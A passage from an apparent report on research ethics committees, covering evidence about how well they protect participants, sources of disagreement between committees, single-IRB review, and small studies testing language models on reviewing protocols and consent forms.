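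More recently, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2025) published an independent evaluation of its own ethics committee's work from 2018 to 2023. The evaluators concluded that the committee plays a critical part in protecting participants and praised its arrangements for emergencies such as the COVID-19 pandemic. They found weaknesses in timeliness, resources, coordination and monitoring, and in how much the rest of the organization knew about research ethics. WHO can act on all of these. The conclusion about protection is harder to establish, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same participants without the committee.

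### Checking the committee's work directly

Another approach is to see whether review improves the documents. In the 1970s survey, committees changed or asked for more information about half the projects, and their most common changes were to the consent forms and procedures. Yet the revised forms were on average no more readable or complete than the originals. Between 96 and 99 percent of the researchers and committee members surveyed believed that review had protected participants at least to some extent. They may have been right, since a committee can protect people in ways that don't appear on a form, but their belief is poor evidence that review protected anyone.

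Experts can also review approved studies a second time. For its 1996 report, the US Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments sampled 125 protocols that federal agencies had approved and funded in the early 1990s. Two people read each set of documents and rated it from 1, for no ethical concerns, to 5, for serious ones. They gave 14 percent a 4 or a 5, and all of those studies posed more than minimal risk. A recurring fault was that consent forms held out hope of benefit from an experimental drug when benefit was very unlikely. A second review can find serious problems, but it uses the second reviewers' judgment as the standard, and they could be wrong too.

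### Planted flaws

A planted-flaw test avoids some of this difficulty because its designers know at least some of what is wrong with the protocol. Goldman and Katz published the classic one in 1982. They sent the same three protocols to 32 committees at major US universities with medical colleges, and 22 reviewed them and recorded their judgments. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form.

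According to the National Academies' summary, a substantial number of the committees approved the flawed designs. They might still have kept the studies from starting, because the committees fairly consistently objected to the consent forms. They were much less consistent about what was wrong with the forms, so a committee could correctly decide that a form needed work and still leave some of its gaps in place.

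The chair of one participating committee objected that judging scientific design was not a committee's job. Goldman and Katz disagreed. The current US rule at least partly supports them, since it requires procedures consistent with sound design. But the exchange shows a weakness in such tests, because the designers and the reviewers have to agree that the committee was responsible for finding a flaw before it can be counted as a miss.

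GAO's undercover test was more realistic because the boards believed they were reviewing a real study. The investigators picked three independent boards, which are outside the organizations whose research they review, partly because these boards seemed to require little initial paperwork. The investigators invented a device to help women heal after surgery, which matched several of the FDA's published examples of significant-risk devices. They kept parts of the protocol vague, forged the researcher's credentials and communicated only by email or fax.

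The first board asked for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level and approved the study unanimously. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe." The investigators had falsely told the board that the FDA had cleared the device for sale, and the board therefore required no further risk assessment. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have turned up no such clearance.

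The second board asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol. The third wanted to see the diagram on which the surgeon would mark the incisions. The investigators could not answer these questions convincingly and withdrew. The third board had voted unanimously to reject the protocol, and one of its members later called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board." The board that approved it, Coast IRB, stopped taking new FDA-regulated studies after the test became public and later closed.

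GAO's test showed that a working board could approve a dangerous study after a full meeting, and that boards able to spot the danger could still miss a forgery. But with one approval from three boards, the sample is too small to estimate a failure rate. Even if GAO had chosen the boards at random, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 to 91 percent.

Planted flaws also measure only how often a committee misses a problem. A committee that objected to everything would find every flaw, but it would do great harm to researchers and to the people who might benefit from their work. A fair test therefore also needs some sound protocols, to count false alarms.

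### What regulators still don't know

GAO concluded in a 2023 report that neither OHRP nor the FDA had ever assessed how well ethics committees protect people, although official bodies had urged such work since the late 1990s. It found no validated measures of this protection, and noted that a committee's contribution is hard to separate from that of the sponsor, the institution and the research staff. It recommended that the agencies examine possible approaches, including mock protocols and peer audits of meetings. The agencies held discussions, and GAO has since closed the recommendation as implemented, though the health department adopted no new measure.

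The most sustained attempt to fill the gap comes from AEREO, the Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight, which began in 2018. In a talk, Holly Fernandez Lynch (2024), one of its leaders, said the outcomes the field wants from committees are obvious but "subjective and amorphous," and so hard to measure. They include participant protection, public trust and socially valuable research, so a committee that blocked every risky study would not count as effective.

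One way to judge a review is to ask whether the committee was reasonable. SACHRP, drawing partly on work by Fernandez Lynch and colleagues, suggests checking whether the committee gives reasons, explains departures from its earlier decisions and avoids clear errors. If critics disagree with a decision but can see the case for it, the committee was probably reasonable. This approach suits value questions better than an answer key does, though SACHRP concedes that it would be very hard to score consistently and could reflect the members' own cultural biases.

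AEREO's *Current Projects* lists a bank of summarized decisions that committees could consult as precedents, and a study of whether institutions collect participants' accounts of their experience. A study of "catches", the problems that committees find before anyone is hurt, was still at the planning stage in fall 2026. It would show how often human reviewers find a serious problem in ordinary work, which is the most useful figure for judging a language model.

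### What to compare a model with

A model that misses one planted flaw in five may make review better or worse, depending on how many the committee using it misses. No one has yet collected that figure, and an ideal committee that reads every page and checks every claim is a poor substitute for comparison, because no such committee appears in the evidence. Real committees have objected to consent forms without finding the gaps in them, left required topics out of their discussions and accepted forged credentials.

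A fair test would compare a committee working as it does now, including its office staff, with the same committee using the model, on comparable protocols with known flaws. An average across committees would not be enough, because a model better than the first board in GAO's test but worse than the third could help the first and harm the third, if the third board's members began to rely on it. The model also should not get credit for what a simpler tool could do. For example, looking up the license number would probably have exposed the forgery that all three boards missed.

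## Deciding which disagreements to remove

Suppose one of the ten committees refuses the opioid study because its state's law requires a parent's permission. Another refuses because the only member who knows about teenage drug use missed the meeting. A measure such as kappa counts both refusals the same way, although the law justifies only the first. An institution that wants a language model to make review more consistent first has to decide which disagreements to remove.

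### The argument for consistency

People who want committees to agree usually argue that committees should treat similar cases alike, that participants deserve equal protection wherever they enroll, and that inconsistency lets researchers choose the most lenient committee.

*Are the criteria for approval sufficient to protect research participants* (2022) states the premise about like cases in terms of quality control. A good process gives nearly the same output for the same input, so a decision should not depend on who sat on the board, which meeting the protocol went to or where it came on the agenda. The paper appears on the website of WCG, which sells ethics review and so has a commercial reason to value uniformity, but probably no one would defend refusing a study because of its place on the agenda.

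It is hard to decide which cases are alike. Ten committees reviewing the opioid protocol read the same document, but each must also consider its own site, and the sites differ in their laws and in how far a teenager must travel for help. The premise that like cases should be treated alike also applies more obviously to one decision-maker than to several. If one committee always lets 16-year-olds decide for themselves and another never does, each is treating like cases alike. Defenders of consistency can answer that all ten committees apply the same federal standards, and that nobody would accept ten tax offices reading the tax code in ten different ways. That answer works for the definite parts of the standards, such as what a consent form must contain, but less well for words such as "reasonable", which leave the committee to judge.

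Equal protection may require different safeguards in different places. Mannan, writing with Tapscott (2026) in *From Inside Ethics Review Boards*, gives the example of signed consent, the default at leading British law schools. A signature can put a Rohingya refugee at risk, so a committee that demanded one from every participant would protect refugees less well than others. In *Research Ethics Committees*, Kirchin, Edwards and Ashcroft (2004) argue more generally that committees can reach different judgments without being unjust to the patients they serve, since a decision can suit one population and not another. They call this the justice argument.

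Under the justice argument, some differences are still unacceptable. If one site's recordings are poorly protected because its committee never asked about them, the teenagers there have a fair complaint, since no local circumstance justifies the weaker protection. But uniformity alone would not help them, because all ten committees could protect participants equally by copying the most careless one. The premise about equal protection therefore supports a minimum that every committee must enforce, but gives little reason to remove differences above it.

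Part of the worry about lenient committees is that researchers could apply to several until one approves. If each committee has a 20 percent chance of approving a dangerous study, and their decisions are independent, a researcher who can apply to five in turn has a 67 percent chance of getting at least one approval. However, most university researchers have to use their own institution's committee. The opportunity to shop around arises mainly with commercial boards and with multi-site studies whose lead researchers propose the reviewing committee. Even if committees continued to disagree, researchers could not quietly try again elsewhere if every committee could see earlier refusals and the reasons for them. English procedures once let researchers resubmit a rejected study to a second committee but kept the first committee's reasoning from it.

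### The case for tolerating difference

Kirchin and colleagues accept that some inconsistency is bad, for instance when it comes from carelessness or conflicting interests, but they oppose trying to eliminate all of it. They give two reasons besides the justice argument. The first is moral pluralism. Committees cannot check their judgments against a single moral truth, and goods such as a teenager's privacy and a parent's claim to be told may have no common scale. The second is due process, since how a committee reaches a decision matters morally, as well as what it decides. In *Research ethics committees: the role of ethics in a regulatory authority*, McGuinness (2008) likewise argues that inconsistent outcomes do not show that the system has failed, and that fair procedure matters most.

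Under pluralism, two opposite decisions can both be defensible, but the committees may still have reached them for poor reasons. A society can also sometimes settle on one rule despite moral disagreement, as legislatures do when they fix an age of consent. A pluralist can accept this and still ask who should set the rule. A legislature decides in public, and voters can remove its members. But if a government office that also promotes research trains committees to give the same answers, the committees are no longer independent of the people they are supposed to check.

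Anyone who defends variation on due process grounds should also want much better records. A researcher who receives two contradictory decisions can tell whether the process was fair only if both committees explain their reasoning, and Trace and Kolstoe found British committee minutes that contradicted themselves.

Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan (2019), in *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?*, describe a "decision-maker's dilemma" for anyone who must regularly make complex moral decisions. Following an algorithm guarantees consistency but leaves out many morally relevant factors, while using discretion lets those factors in but produces inconsistent decisions. Friesen and colleagues compare ethics review with criminal sentencing, where judges face the same choice, and favor discretion with safeguards to improve consistency.

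A fixed rule for the opioid study might require researchers to always involve the parents of anyone under 16. Every committee could apply it identically, but it would treat a 15-year-old whose father supplies the drugs exactly like one whose parents would be shocked and helpful. Discretion lets a committee distinguish the two cases, but another committee may then decide similar cases differently.

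Ethics review lacks two checks that sentencing has. A judge usually gives reasons in open court, and a higher court can correct a sentence that is far outside the normal range. An American ethics committee deliberates in private, and nobody in its institution can overturn a rejection. So the argument for trusting judges with discretion applies to ethics committees only if they acquire similar checks.

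The dilemma is also less strict than it sounds, because a committee can follow rules on some questions and use discretion on others. A language model doesn't fit exactly into either category, because it can respond to a detail that no rule anticipated, such as the father who supplies the drugs, but weighs that detail in a way that nobody wrote down or agreed to.

*Is IRB variability really a bad thing?* proposes that committees routinely review one another's decisions and open them to public comment, so that a disagreement between two boards starts a discussion from which both can learn. The idea is attractive, but the system it defends mostly doesn't exist. When ten committees each write privately to the same research team, only that team learns anything from the differences.

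### Where the differences come from

Local review is easiest to defend if committees reach different decisions because their communities have different values. Klitzman (2011), in *How local IRBs view central IRBs in the US*, found little support for that explanation in two-hour telephone interviews with 46 chairs, administrators and members from 34 institutions. All preferred local review to central review. Many said that only a local committee could reflect its community's values, but no interviewee gave a clear example of two communities whose values differed.

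A chair in a rural area came closest, saying that people there were harder to recruit for invasive studies than people in the city where he had trained. But he attributed this to unfamiliarity with research, and added that some patients would have to drive three hours. When interviewees described how committees differed, they talked about how "nitpicky" or "pro-research" a board was. Klitzman traced such differences to the chair, the more vocal members and the institution's history. Several boards had become more cautious after federal audits or research shutdowns at their institutions, or for fear of such actions.

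In *Central IRBs*, a trade-press report, Klitzman adds that even a single committee can make inconsistent decisions, which community values could hardly explain. *Ethics Outside the Box*, which argues for publishing committees' decisions, makes a similar point about committees that serve the same locality but decide very differently.

Klitzman's finding has limits. He designed the interviews to study research integrity, and the comparison of local with central review arose during them. Only one of the 46 interviewees was a community member of a committee, the kind of member most likely to know what local residents think. Of the 44 whose ethnicity he reports, 43 were white. One chair suspected that local values mattered less in "very white and affluent areas like ours" but might matter a great deal in Alabama. Such a group could easily overlook differences in values that others would notice.

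The interviews do contain a good example of local knowledge. Researchers wanted to study parenting skills among young mothers who lived alone without family to help them. The committee knew that the hospital chosen for the study accepted only patients who paid privately, so the poorer mothers who might benefit most would not be there. It asked the researchers to advertise in other clinics as well. The protocol met almost every requirement, and a distant reviewer would probably have passed it. The committee contributed a fact about the hospital that any community would have considered relevant. Local committees may therefore be needed because they know such facts, rather than for the reason they give.

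Local knowledge can also distort review. One administrator described a vice-dean who had pressed the committee for a favorable decision. The committee then examined the vice-dean's later studies more closely, which may have been wise but made a protocol's treatment depend partly on who submitted it.

Laura Stark, who spent a year observing the meetings of three boards, offers another explanation. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Multisite and Multidisciplinary Studies*, she said that members compare a new protocol with cases they have already decided, which she calls local precedents, and rarely reason from broad rules such as the Common Rule. In an interview with Inside Higher Ed, she described showing 18 boards the same imaginary study of whether employers screen former convicts by race, and getting very different responses. She also found that members often arrive at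 a meeting in disagreement and leave in genuine agreement, so the result depends a good deal on who counts as an expert and who speaks well.

Decisions based on precedent are easier to defend than decisions that depend on committee members' personalities, because a committee that follows its past decisions treats like cases alike, as the argument for consistency recommends. But if one committee's first study of teenage drug use went smoothly and another's ended with a leaked recording, each can follow its own precedent for years and the two will keep disagreeing. Making each committee more consistent with itself could even make their disagreement permanent.

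Stark doubts that removing judgment would improve review, and would rather change which precedents members use. A network of related studies can share one committee and so one set of precedents. Reviewers from the researcher's own discipline are less likely to compare an interview study with a drug trial. Committees can also consult a shared store of past decisions. At present they rely on memory, so boards whose members rarely change become rigid and boards with high turnover forget what they decided. According to *IRBs strive to improve consistency of study protocol decisions*, AEREO is building such a store and learned from its pilot that committees need to write summaries for it as they review each protocol.

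### Sorting disagreements into four bins

For these reasons, it seems better to sort disagreements by cause before trying to remove any. When two committees disagree about a protocol, someone can take the following steps for each disputed point.

1. **Errors of fact or rule.** Check each committee's reasons against the protocol, the evidence and the regulation. Correct any mistake and see whether the disagreement survives.
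2. **Local law and conditions.** Ask each committee whether it would change its answer if the study took place at the other's site. If so, keep the difference and record the reason for it.
3. **Chance.** Give the protocol to the same committee some months later, or to a different panel of its members. If the answer changes although nothing relevant has, try to reduce the variation.
4. **Reasonable difference in values.** Put the remaining disagreements here if each committee can give a reason that the other recognizes as relevant but weighs differently. Leave the difference alone and publish the reasons, unless a body with the authority to do so decides the question for everyone.

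A disagreement is classed as one about values only after the other explanations fail, so any undetected error will be misclassified as a difference in values. English administrative law has a helpful test of reasonableness, which a decision fails if the decision-maker considered something irrelevant, ignored something relevant or reached an absurd conclusion. A committee can pass this test even when most other committees disagree with it.

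Chance can have a large effect even when every member has settled views. A committee of 12 might have seven members who oppose leaving parents out of the opioid study and five who support it. Suppose only seven members attend, the fewest the rule allows. If attendance is random and nobody changes their mind, supporters will be in the majority in 196 of the 792 possible combinations of attendees, or at about one meeting in four. Discussion could make the outcome more or less stable. If Stark is right about persuasion, whether one respected pediatrician attends might matter more than how many members start on each side.

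The table applies the procedure to the disputed points in the ten-site study.

| Point in dispute | Bin | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Does the $150 count as a direct benefit to the teenager? | Error of rule, if a committee says yes | Correct it |
| Should members count the risk that the findings lead to a crackdown on drug users? | Error of rule, if a committee does | Correct it |
| What must interviewers report about abuse at home? | Local law | Keep the difference and cite the statute |
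| May a 17-year-old take part without a parent's permission under state law? | Local law, where the law is clear | Get a legal opinion where it is not |
| Does the interview stay within minimal risk? | Between rule and values | Make each committee say whose daily life it used for comparison |
| Is $150 too much? | Between local conditions, rule and values | Compare it with local wages, then discuss what is left |
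| Should parents know about the drug use? | Values, partly dependent on missing evidence | Publish the reasons and collect the evidence |
| Did anyone ask where the recordings are kept? | Chance, if the answer depends on who attended | Make it a standing question |

Minimal risk is a hard case because new guidance can turn a difference in values into a matter of following a rule. The general definition does not specify whose daily life to use, so two committees can choose different comparisons without either misreading the text. If OHRP specified the comparison, one of them would be making an error. A chair in Klitzman's study wanted more guidance of this kind, complaining that committees had none on what counts as a slight increase over minimal risk in studies of children. Settling a difference in values this way may be worth doing, but it deserves the public consultation that any new rule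 would get.

Payment is difficult for a similar reason. Robertson, writing for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, says one university's committee let him tell participants for years how much he would pay them. Another university's committee then forbade it as undue influence. Both were interpreting the same phrase in the same regulation. If the payment itself is acceptable, it is hard to see how truthfully stating the amount could be improper, so this disagreement looks more like the result of an error than of a difference in values. Disagreements over the size of a payment are harder to classify. Part of the disagreement over $150 may disappear when committees compare it with local wages, since the same sum replaces more hours of work at some sites than at others, but the rest is probably a reasonable difference in values.

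Unsettled law creates another hard case. If two committees in one state disagree about whether an interview counts as addiction care, the same statutes apply to both, so one of them is probably wrong. Nobody can say which until a court or the state's lawyers decide. The sensible course is to treat the question as one of law and not let members settle it by how they feel about parents.

Committees may also disagree because evidence is missing. One may believe that most parents who learn of the drug use will help, while another believes that many will become violent. The two may share the same values and disagree only about how parents would react, which nobody has established. It would be unfair to both to call this an error, but treating it as a difference in values would discourage anyone from finding out who is right.

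A committee that became cautious after a federal audit doesn't fit the bins well either. It would pass the repeat test because it would give the same cautious answer every time, but the audit has no bearing on the opioid study or the teenagers in it. The caution should be classed as chance, because participants are exposed to it by an accident of the institution's past. The repeat test will miss this kind of variation, so the procedure must also include asking committees for their reasons and checking that those reasons concern the study.

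Sorting every comment in every letter would take too much time, so institutions could start with points that change a determination or comments that recur. They should also expect disputes over the sorting itself. A member who thinks parents have a right to know may see the waiver as a plain violation of the rule and resent being told that this is one reasonable opinion among several.

### Single-committee review as an earlier attempt

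The United States has already tried to standardize review without AI, by sending multi-site studies to a single committee. Institutions rarely used this option for decades, and Dove (2019) cites their concerns about liability and their belief in the value of local review. The FDA issued guidance in 2006 to encourage central review of clinical trials. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* (Hahn, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) traces how central review then became a requirement. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) required a single committee for the multi-site studies it funds from January 2018, and the Common Rule extended the requirement to most federally funded multi-site research from January 2020. In September 2022 the FDA proposed a similar requirement for the studies it regulates.

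The main argument for having a single committee review each study was efficiency, but there was also an ethical one. Jerry Menikoff, then director of OHRP, argued in 2010 that when many committees review the same study, each may feel less responsible for it and so allow risks to participants that a single accountable committee would have stopped.

Under the usual arrangement, one reviewing committee decides for every site, and the other institutions agree to rely on its decision. *The SMART IRB platform* (Cobb, Witte and colleagues, 2019) describes a standard agreement that more than 580 institutions had joined by then, so they don't have to negotiate new terms for every study. The reviewing committee must consider the state laws, policies and other local factors that the relying institutions report to it. The committee also lets each site adapt limited parts of the consent form, such as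 the local contacts and the terms of compensation for injury. The relying institutions remain responsible for protecting participants and for what their researchers do.

The results on speed are mixed. Serdoz, Edwards and colleagues (2022), in *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)*, report data from an online platform they run for single-committee review. The reviewing committee took a median of 33 days to approve the lead site and 12 days to approve each relying site after receiving its submission. But in 2020 a median of 108 days passed between the lead site's approval and a relying site's submission. The relying institution's review office took a median of 17 of those days, and the lead team took a median of 16 to prepare the submission. Serdoz and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining delay came from local researchers working out their institution's new procedures. They also report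 that the wait has been getting shorter. The platform has no matching figures for the older system, so the data cannot show whether single-committee review saved time overall.

The new arrangement also created a new kind of mistake. Serdoz and colleagues heard of researchers who began a study after their own institution had recorded its local requirements, unaware that they still needed the reviewing committee's approval. Others went to the reviewing committee without going through their institution. These reports are anecdotal, but starting research without approval is among the most serious breaches the system exists to prevent.

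Pearl O'Rourke described similar confusion at the National Academies' workshop. She helped run single-committee review for NeuroNEXT, a network of about 25 medical centers that tests treatments for rare neurological diseases. The network needed 57 agreements because so many centers had affiliates with their own arrangements. Every site had accepted the central committee's authority in advance, yet some still insisted that the first protocol needed their own committee's approval. O'Rourke thought a single committee could improve efficiency and perhaps quality, but called a mandate for all multi-site research "unconscionable" because the proposal had not dealt with the cost and complexity.

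There is much less evidence on quality. Klitzman cites a study which found that central review reduced time, staff effort and costs, but the study did not assess the quality of the reviews. His interviewees thought central committees varied as much as local ones. Several praised the National Cancer Institute's committee for adult trials and disliked its counterpart for children's trials, which one chair said produced consent forms that "leave my head spinning." Another described a citywide committee whose members arrived with four pages of handwritten notes on a very small study. The interviewees were defending their own committees against a rival, so their opinions are weak evidence of quality, but those opinions do make it plausible that centralizing review replaces variation between sites with variation between central boards.

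How well a single committee learns about local conditions depends on what it asks. A short form suggested for users of the SMART IRB agreement had only three questions, about state laws, community or cultural differences, and whether 18 is the age of majority. On the IREx platform, each institution fills in a lasting profile covering mandatory reporting and the circumstances that affect the age of consent, then answers further questions about each study. For the opioid interviews, these profiles would give a single committee much of the state law it needed from all ten sites. They would be less likely to reveal a fact such as the private hospital's admission policy, because the people filling them in would have to realize that the policy mattered.

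## Testing what models catch and miss in protocols

A language model can make committees more consistent only if it can find what matters in a protocol. Researchers have tested this on a small scale, mostly with older models, and have often graded the answers themselves. Their tests cover four tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

| Task | Example from the opioid study | What testers can compare the answer with |
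|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Where will the researchers keep the recordings? | The protocol |
| Rule-checking | Does the consent form mention the duty to report abuse? | The form and the rule |
| Issue-spotting | Could a signed form expose a teenager? | Flaws planted in advance, or experts' lists |
| Weighing | Is the knowledge worth that risk? | Nothing that everyone accepts |

Most of the evidence concerns extraction and rule-checking. A few small tests cover issue-spotting, and there is almost nothing on weighing.

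### Extracting facts from a protocol

*Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* tests only how well models extract information from a protocol. The researchers used a mock protocol that Japan's health ministry had published for training. It described a trial of the cancer drug trastuzumab in patients with no standard treatment left. They asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, to extract the study's aims and background, its design, and the risks and benefits to participants. Each model did each task ten times, in a new session each time, and one researcher compared the answers with the documents.

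Both models got the design, risks and benefits right in every run. On the aims and background, GPT-4o was fully right in eight runs and GPT-4 in three, and their other answers were partly right. One mistake was shortening "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab", which omits that the drug is a biosimilar, a near copy of the original made by another manufacturer.

The researchers rated the reproducibility of both models as high on every task, including the one that GPT-4 got fully right only three times in ten. They called a model highly reproducible if at least eight of its ten answers matched the protocol fully or partly, whether or not the answers matched one another.

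### Repeatable answers and correct answers

The same researchers also compared two ways of asking GPT-4o for the benefits to participants. In a customized prompt, they told the model to take the benefits from sections 16.3.1 and 16.3.2 of the protocol. In all ten runs it listed exactly two, more thorough follow-up and more treatment options. In a standard prompt, they told the model that it was a committee reviewer and asked for the benefits without saying where to look. The model then listed 5.3 benefits on average (standard deviation 1.8, range three to eight). Over the ten runs, these fell into ten categories.

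The researchers concluded that the customized prompt was both more consistent and more accurate. It was more consistent, but whether it was more accurate depends on whether those two sections contain every benefit, which the experiment did not test. Several of the extra items from the standard prompt do look wrong. Protecting personal information is a duty to participants, not a benefit of joining, and evaluating whether the drug works mainly helps later patients. But the standard prompt also listed a lower financial burden, which could be a real benefit if the trial supplies an expensive drug for free. If the protocol mentions this only in a section on costs, the customized prompt will miss it in every run.

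The customized prompt gave repeatable answers largely because a person had already found the answer and told the model where to look. A prompt that told the model to always answer "none" would give equally repeatable answers. One prompt also specified the answer format more precisely than the other, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of format from that of reading less.

Suppose an ethics office tells a model to list the risks of the opioid study using only the section headed "Risks". In that section the researchers mention distress during the interview, but their plan to keep named recordings on a laptop appears under "Data management". Ten runs would produce matching lists, none of which would mention the danger that the recordings could expose participants. With a broader prompt, the model might catch this danger in six runs out of ten, but it would also make some silly complaints.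 The office would probably trust the first prompt more, because nothing in its output would suggest that anything was missing.

### Checking documents against rules

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review*, a 2025 preprint, compares how well three AI assistants check participant information sheets, the documents that tell people what a trial involves. The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot 32 standard questions, based on Health Research Authority guidance, about six clinical trial applications. They report that Claude was the most accurate, made up the least information and found the most departures from the guidance. Two blinded reviewers rated 78 percent of Claude's answers "very good", compared with 57 percent for ChatGPT and 45 percent for Copilot. Claude was also the fastest, taking about seven minutes, compared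 with 14 and 23 for the others.

Most of the queries checked whether the sheet contained particular items, including undefined abbreviations, British spelling, a contact for complaints and the standard wording on data protection. For risk, the assistant only had to confirm that the sheet had a section on potential risks and copy it out. A sheet that listed bruising from a blood test but omitted liver damage from the drug could pass. These checks could still save time, because committees in the sleep box exercise often commented on details of this kind.

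The largest test is narrower and concerns whether consent forms from clinical trials allow other uses of participants' data. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* (Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues, 2026) describes a retrieval system that the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim built on GPT-4.1. The system answers 21 questions about each form, such as whether independent researchers may use the data. For most questions, the possible answers are yes, no or not mentioned. On an initial set of 438 forms, 82 percent of the answers were correct. The team then revised the prompts in three rounds while testing the system on another 488 forms, and about 90 percent of the answers on those forms were correct.

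The system got all 21 answers right on only 186 of the 488 forms, or 38 percent. If the errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 9 percent, so the errors must have clustered on certain forms. The system got every answer right on all ten Norwegian forms and on 32 of the 39 Polish ones, but on only six of 51 from South Korea and one of 15 from Japan. Amugongo and colleagues suspect that the writing system or the structure of the language may be responsible. An institution that tested the system only on Norwegian forms would have learned little about how it would perform on South Korean ones.

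One of the 21 questions was whether the form contains any other restriction on reusing the data. The published figures give this table.

| | Form has a restriction | Form has none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reports a restriction | 10 | 43 | 53 |
| System reports none | 98 | 337 | 435 |
| Total | 108 | 380 | 488 |

The system found ten of the 108 restrictions and raised 43 false alarms. It was right on 71 percent of the forms, but a program that always answered "no restriction" would have been right on 78 percent. After the last revision of the prompts, accuracy on this question reached 84 percent on 104 forms, although a drop in false alarms alone could explain the improvement. Restrictions have no standard wording, and Amugongo and colleagues say people find them hard to spot too. Restrictions limit what others may do with a participant's data, so missing them could do more harm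 than most other errors.

In nearly half of its wrong answers, the system inferred a yes or a no about something the form did not mention. It supported its answers with real quotations from the form, so a busy reviewer who checked only that the quotation existed would have accepted the mistake.

The grading was not independent, because the experts who judged the answers were also co-authors. For the second set of forms, they settled the correct answers while comparing them with the system's, which may have influenced their decisions. The team also put a phrase from one of the test forms into the final prompts as an example. However, the system took about two minutes per form and a person took seven, so a reviewer who knew that the system was bad at finding restrictions could use the saved time to look for them.

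### Spotting ethical issues

A good committee member notices problems that no checklist mentions. In *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?* (2024), Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, two researchers in Bahrain, describe an early test of whether models can do this. They gave four models seven case studies and asked about eligibility, vulnerable participants, what the consent document should disclose, the balance of risks and benefits, and whether a placebo was justified. With a single prompt, the models did poorly in some cases on the placebo, the risks to participants and ways to reduce those risks. Multiple prompts improved the answers in all three areas.

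Someone who knows to ask whether a placebo is justified has already spotted the issue. The test is therefore better evidence that models can discuss an issue someone has named than that they would raise it unprompted. Grohmann notes another weakness: the cases had been published, so they could have been in the models' training data.

Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan later tested three platforms on ten cases. The American Dental Association's *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI*, a short news item, reports that the platforms identified conflicts of interest, vulnerable populations, gaps in procedures and violations of good clinical practice. It gives no counts of what the platforms found or missed.

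In the first of these tests, the models also wrote consent documents for the seven cases. The drafts had all the basic elements, but they used jargon and sometimes left out potential risks. In a larger project, a team at the University of Michigan Medical School used models such as GPT-4o to build a tool that drafts the short section of key information the revised Common Rule requires at the start of a consent form. The tool drafts this section from the rest of the form, but an early version described a prostate cancer study as research on Alzheimer's disease.

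After 11 versions, members and staff of the school's ethics committees assessed key-information sections for 18 studies without knowing whether a person or the tool had written them. The tool's account of the benefits was accurate according to 84 percent of reviewers, but only 42 percent said the same of its account of the risks. Some reviewers also found errors about risks in sections that people had written and a committee had approved, so the human drafts were not a reliable standard either. But a summary that describes the benefits correctly and the risks incorrectly makes a study look better than it is.

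Grohmann's own test of EthicAlly, a prototype built on Claude Sonnet 4, comes closer to a planted-flaw test. Grohmann had ChatGPT-4o write 25 fictional social-science proposals, each with a particular ethical problem, and told it to hide the problem as if to deceive a committee. EthicAlly found the intended problem in 24 of them, though with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 80 percent to almost 100. The exception was a plan to encourage homeless people to take jobs. Grohmann thought it imposed social norms on them, while EthicAlly at first classed it as harmless, which looks more like a difference in values than an oversight.

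These results probably overstate how well the tool would do on real applications. Grohmann chose the problems, built the tool and graded its answers. Flaws planted by one model may also be easier for another model to find than real ones, which are often a missing detail or a mismatch between two documents.

Grohmann also reports no false-alarm rate, and EthicAlly raises many objections. In one example, the planted problem was that the head of an orthopedic ward would interview his own patients. EthicAlly identified it and gave the study the worst possible risk score, but also listed five more numbered concerns and several missing documents. One suggestion was to consider excluding patients whose pain medication might impair their judgment. In a study of recovery from joint replacement, that could exclude many of the people the researchers wanted to interview.

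### Comparing models with ethicists

*Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (Hey, Walsh and Mustafaraj) compares reviews of a lightly adapted version of a real research proposal. The proposal was to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about "Sephora kids", children who promote beauty products online. Two ethicists reviewed it independently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each reviewed it five times, with nearly the same instructions.

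The two ethicists raised 12 issues between them but agreed on only three: bias in the data, privacy and the vulnerability of the children. All ten model reports covered these three, as well as whether the researchers could justify doing without consent, which only one ethicist discussed. On the most obvious issues, then, the models were at least as dependable as the two experts.

The models differed more on other points. All five GPT-4o reports mentioned bias in the selection of subjects, but none of the Claude reports did. One run of GPT-4o would have caught what a sixth run of Claude probably would not, so rerunning the same model is a poor way to find what it misses. None of the reports addressed whether the study counted as research on human subjects. One of the ethicists did ask this, and the answer determines whether an ethics committee needs to review the study.

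Every model report listed between six and nine issues, and both models averaged 7.6. Hey and colleagues think the number depends more on the usual length of a model's answer than on the proposal. If they are right, a model might list about as many problems for a harmless study as for a dangerous one, and staff could not use the number to decide which studies need a full meeting.

The university's committee had approved the proposal as exempt, after its staff made sure precautions were in place. Nobody asked the models for a determination, so the test doesn't establish whether they would have agreed. A long list of concerns doesn't rule out an exemption, since a reviewer can raise an issue and then decide the researchers have dealt with it.

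For the same reason, the test provides no evidence about weighing competing considerations. EthicAlly does weigh them in a few of Grohmann's examples. For instance, it accepted spoken consent from undocumented migrants because a paper record of contact with foreign researchers could put them at risk. Many committees would probably do the same, but nobody has compared EthicAlly's risk scores with a committee's decisions on the same proposals.

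### A comparison with journal editors' decisions

Journal peer review, a related task, allows a more direct comparison with real decisions. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, which had accepted half and rejected half. A language model reviewed each manuscript once, and its recommendation matched the journal's decision for 27 of the 40 (67.5 percent). The majority view of the human reviewers matched for 23 of 32 (71.9 percent), excluding tied votes. Two editors who did not know who had written each review scored the model's reviews higher, at an average of 13.2 out of 14 against 11.4 for the human reviews.

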